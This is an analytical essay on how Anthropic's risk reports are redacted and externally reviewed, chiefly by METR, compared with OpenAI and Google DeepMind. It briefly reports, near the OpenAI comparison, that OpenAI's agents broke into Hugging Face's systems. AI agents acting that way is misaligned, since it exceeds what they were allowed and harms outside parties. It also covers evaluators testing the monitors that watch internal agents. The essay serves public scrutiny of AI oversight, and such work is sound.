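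Readers of the August report had to accept Anthropic's own test scores for Model 2, and they couldn't tell how many similar models existed. Anthropic has to cover an internal model only if the risks could be significantly greater than in an earlier report, so it could now leave out a slightly stronger successor to Model 2 that it used in the same way.

### What Anthropic may redact

In the RSP, Anthropic lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redacting a risk report, and says there may be others. Since July it has had to disclose every redaction, and it aims to justify each one briefly, though often only in very general terms. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but not whether it would reassure or alarm them. The private version of the August report was less reassuring about the pace of research than the public one.

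Anthropic must give the full text to at least 200 employees. All staff with regular security clearance receive a version with minimal redactions; until July, they received the full text. Anthropic said it made the change because some information might be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

Anthropic employees who see the full text can compare it with the public version and object if that version is misleading. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. This is a useful check, but they presumably can't publish the confidential evidence, and many probably own shares in the company.

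The RSP's test for a "significantly redacted" report considers only what Anthropic removed from the report, so it misses evidence that Anthropic never included.

METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet that section of the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A company could therefore pass the redaction test by briefly summarising its evidence instead of including it in full and redacting it.

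### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must get a full external review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can request a review of all or part of any report. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to get the LTBT's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the trustees regularly.

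The LTBT can use these powers to demand a second opinion, but it may choose a private review, which would not directly help the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the LTBT. He also thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic's reviewers need experience in evaluating dangerous AI, including an understanding of how tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their managers can have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of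 anyone at Anthropic.

METR largely fits this description. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. AI companies give it access to models and free tokens to run them. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But it still needs access to models, and a company that disliked its findings could refuse to work with it again. The conflict rules also don't mention donations from Anthropic's employees, which Karnofsky identified as a possible problem for reviewers.

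Anthropic redacts the reviewers' copy of the report only where the law prohibits disclosure or where it has to protect its legal rights. Reviewers assess the report's evidence and reasoning and decide whether they agree with its conclusions. They must also say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of their disagreements with the report depend on the redacted material. The last requirement is particularly useful because readers can learn from it that the missing text supports a different conclusion.

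The main weakness of the reviews is that they come late. Anthropic has a week after sharing an approved report with the board and the LTBT to send it to reviewers, and it asks them to comment within 30 days. A review can therefore affect the next decision more easily than the one it examines. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT see the report, but doesn't yet require this.

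METR's two reviews of the August report, which were not required, came out 67 and 83 days after the report. By the time the second appeared, the evidence was almost four months old.

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether the company has followed the RSP's main procedures. The third party could confirm that a risk report came out on time, but it isn't meant to judge whether the report was right.

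### How much control Anthropic keeps over METR's findings

METR's terms have varied by project. For its first review, in October 2025, METR received the redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot sabotage report, and Anthropic asked it to comment on the redactions (Anthropic, 2025). METR also saw the unredacted report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In autumn 2026, it worked under several arrangements at once.

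| METR's work | What it could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal version of the report | A veto |
| Review and study of automated research, 5 November | The private report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | A right to redact anything non-public, while METR could say that it had done so |
| Embedded evaluation, announced 15 October | Access similar to an employee's | No veto, but a right to require some redactions |

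A veto can mislead readers more than a right to redact. If a company commissioned four reviews and blocked the most critical one, the public would see three fairly favourable reviews and have no reason to suspect that a fourth existed. Anthropic did let METR publish its doubts about the methodology in October, so the veto didn't prevent all criticism.

For the November work, METR could also disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to protect. Readers could see METR's conclusion and roughly how much of the supporting evidence was missing.

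Brinsa explains that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR still received more access than it expected, including measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, and forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic also chooses which outsiders to work with. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A developer that can choose its evaluators has some influence over the results, even if it never edits their reports.

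### Embedded evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

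Six METR employees now have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Both are true, but the power to redact matters more to anyone who wants to check the conclusions. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared for their trade secrets.

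Embedded evaluators could find problems that reviewers of a finished report would miss. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions as managers make them, and talk to staff directly. An evaluator who had asked which systems ran without classifiers might have found the gap on the contractor platforms before Anthropic did.

Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

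Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but any firm has an incentive to please a client that could decline to renew its contract. Pooled funding would weaken that incentive, especially if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

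Giving evaluators more access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and someone later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either incident. Evaluators who hold evidence about the strongest models will need security close to that of the companies they evaluate, which would be expensive for a nonprofit.

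### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind show outsiders

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly publish their safety findings about particular models, while Anthropic also reports on a schedule.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where its findings appear | Risk reports and system cards | System cards | Reports on individual models |
| What mainly sets the timing | The calendar and model releases | Model releases | Model releases |
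| How outsiders might learn of a dangerous internal model | A risk report or off-cycle update | A voluntary announcement, as with Astra in August 2026 | It aims to inform governments if the risk is serious and unmitigated |
| Outside evaluators who have seen more | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | METR | METR |

If OpenAI or Google DeepMind kept a model like Model 2 for internal use, it might never appear in a system card or model report, because those cover models the companies release. California would receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the model's internal use, but the public wouldn't. Anthropic's public reporting includes some internal models, which is a clear advantage, although outsiders still rely on Anthropic to decide which ones are risky enough to include.

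OpenAI has given outsiders more access than its system cards alone suggest. METR (2025) assessed the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 and published a summary. METR has since tested the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and has tested Anthropic's monitoring systems too. It has also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. These projects examine particular models, safeguards and incidents, and don't give the public a regular account of whether OpenAI's overall risk is rising.

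There is less public evidence of outside access at Google DeepMind. METR lists the company as a participant in its pilot risk assessments. Google also took part in the Frontier Risk Report, but readers can't use its joint findings to check Google's claims about its own safeguards.

### The dispute over evidence of faster research

Anthropic says it redacted parts of METR's November study mainly because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, added that the details were commercially sensitive.

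The safety argument for withholding research methods is reasonable. If Anthropic revealed which technique had removed a bottleneck, its competitors could copy it and speed up, and the disclosure would add to the risk it was meant to expose. Measurements can also help competitors, for example by showing which line of research is worth funding. But a single figure for the overall pace reveals much less and can't help anyone build a better model. METR was able to publish one such figure, 1.97, which it calculated from one leading indicator.

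Anthropic also has a commercial reason to redact details that would help competitors accelerate, because it would lose its lead by publishing them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety or commercial concerns decided a particular redaction. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Brinsa mainly objects to the delay between an internal advance and its disclosure. If each model helps to build the next, that delay uses up the time outsiders have to respond. Redacting information about automated research is therefore more harmful than redacting information about most other threats. A reader who learns six months late how well a filter worked can still ask for a better one, but after six months of undisclosed acceleration, a developer may have built another generation of models.

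Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting METR's study at all. He thinks METR is implying that the private evidence supports a stronger case than the one it could publish. He also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. Legislators could then examine the evidence without giving it to every competitor, although they would need technical help to interpret it and might not keep it secret.

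Anthropic could also let a second evaluator, independent of METR, examine the same evidence. If both reached similar conclusions, the public would depend less on one team's judgement. METR's researchers disagreed about the findings, so a second opinion would be informative even if it differed.

The public first learned from an amended share prospectus that Anthropic had met its automated-research threshold. The RSP doesn't appear to have required an earlier or separate announcement. The next risk report wasn't due for three months, and off-cycle updates concern particular models, not the pace of research. Without the share offering, Anthropic might have been able to wait until February 2027 to disclose this and still follow its policy.

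As a listed company, Anthropic will have to keep publishing information that matters to investors. Some of it will probably be relevant to safety, but investors and the public need different information. For example, a financial filing might include a doubling in the pace of research, because that could increase revenue, but omit the evidence about whether anyone can control the resulting models.
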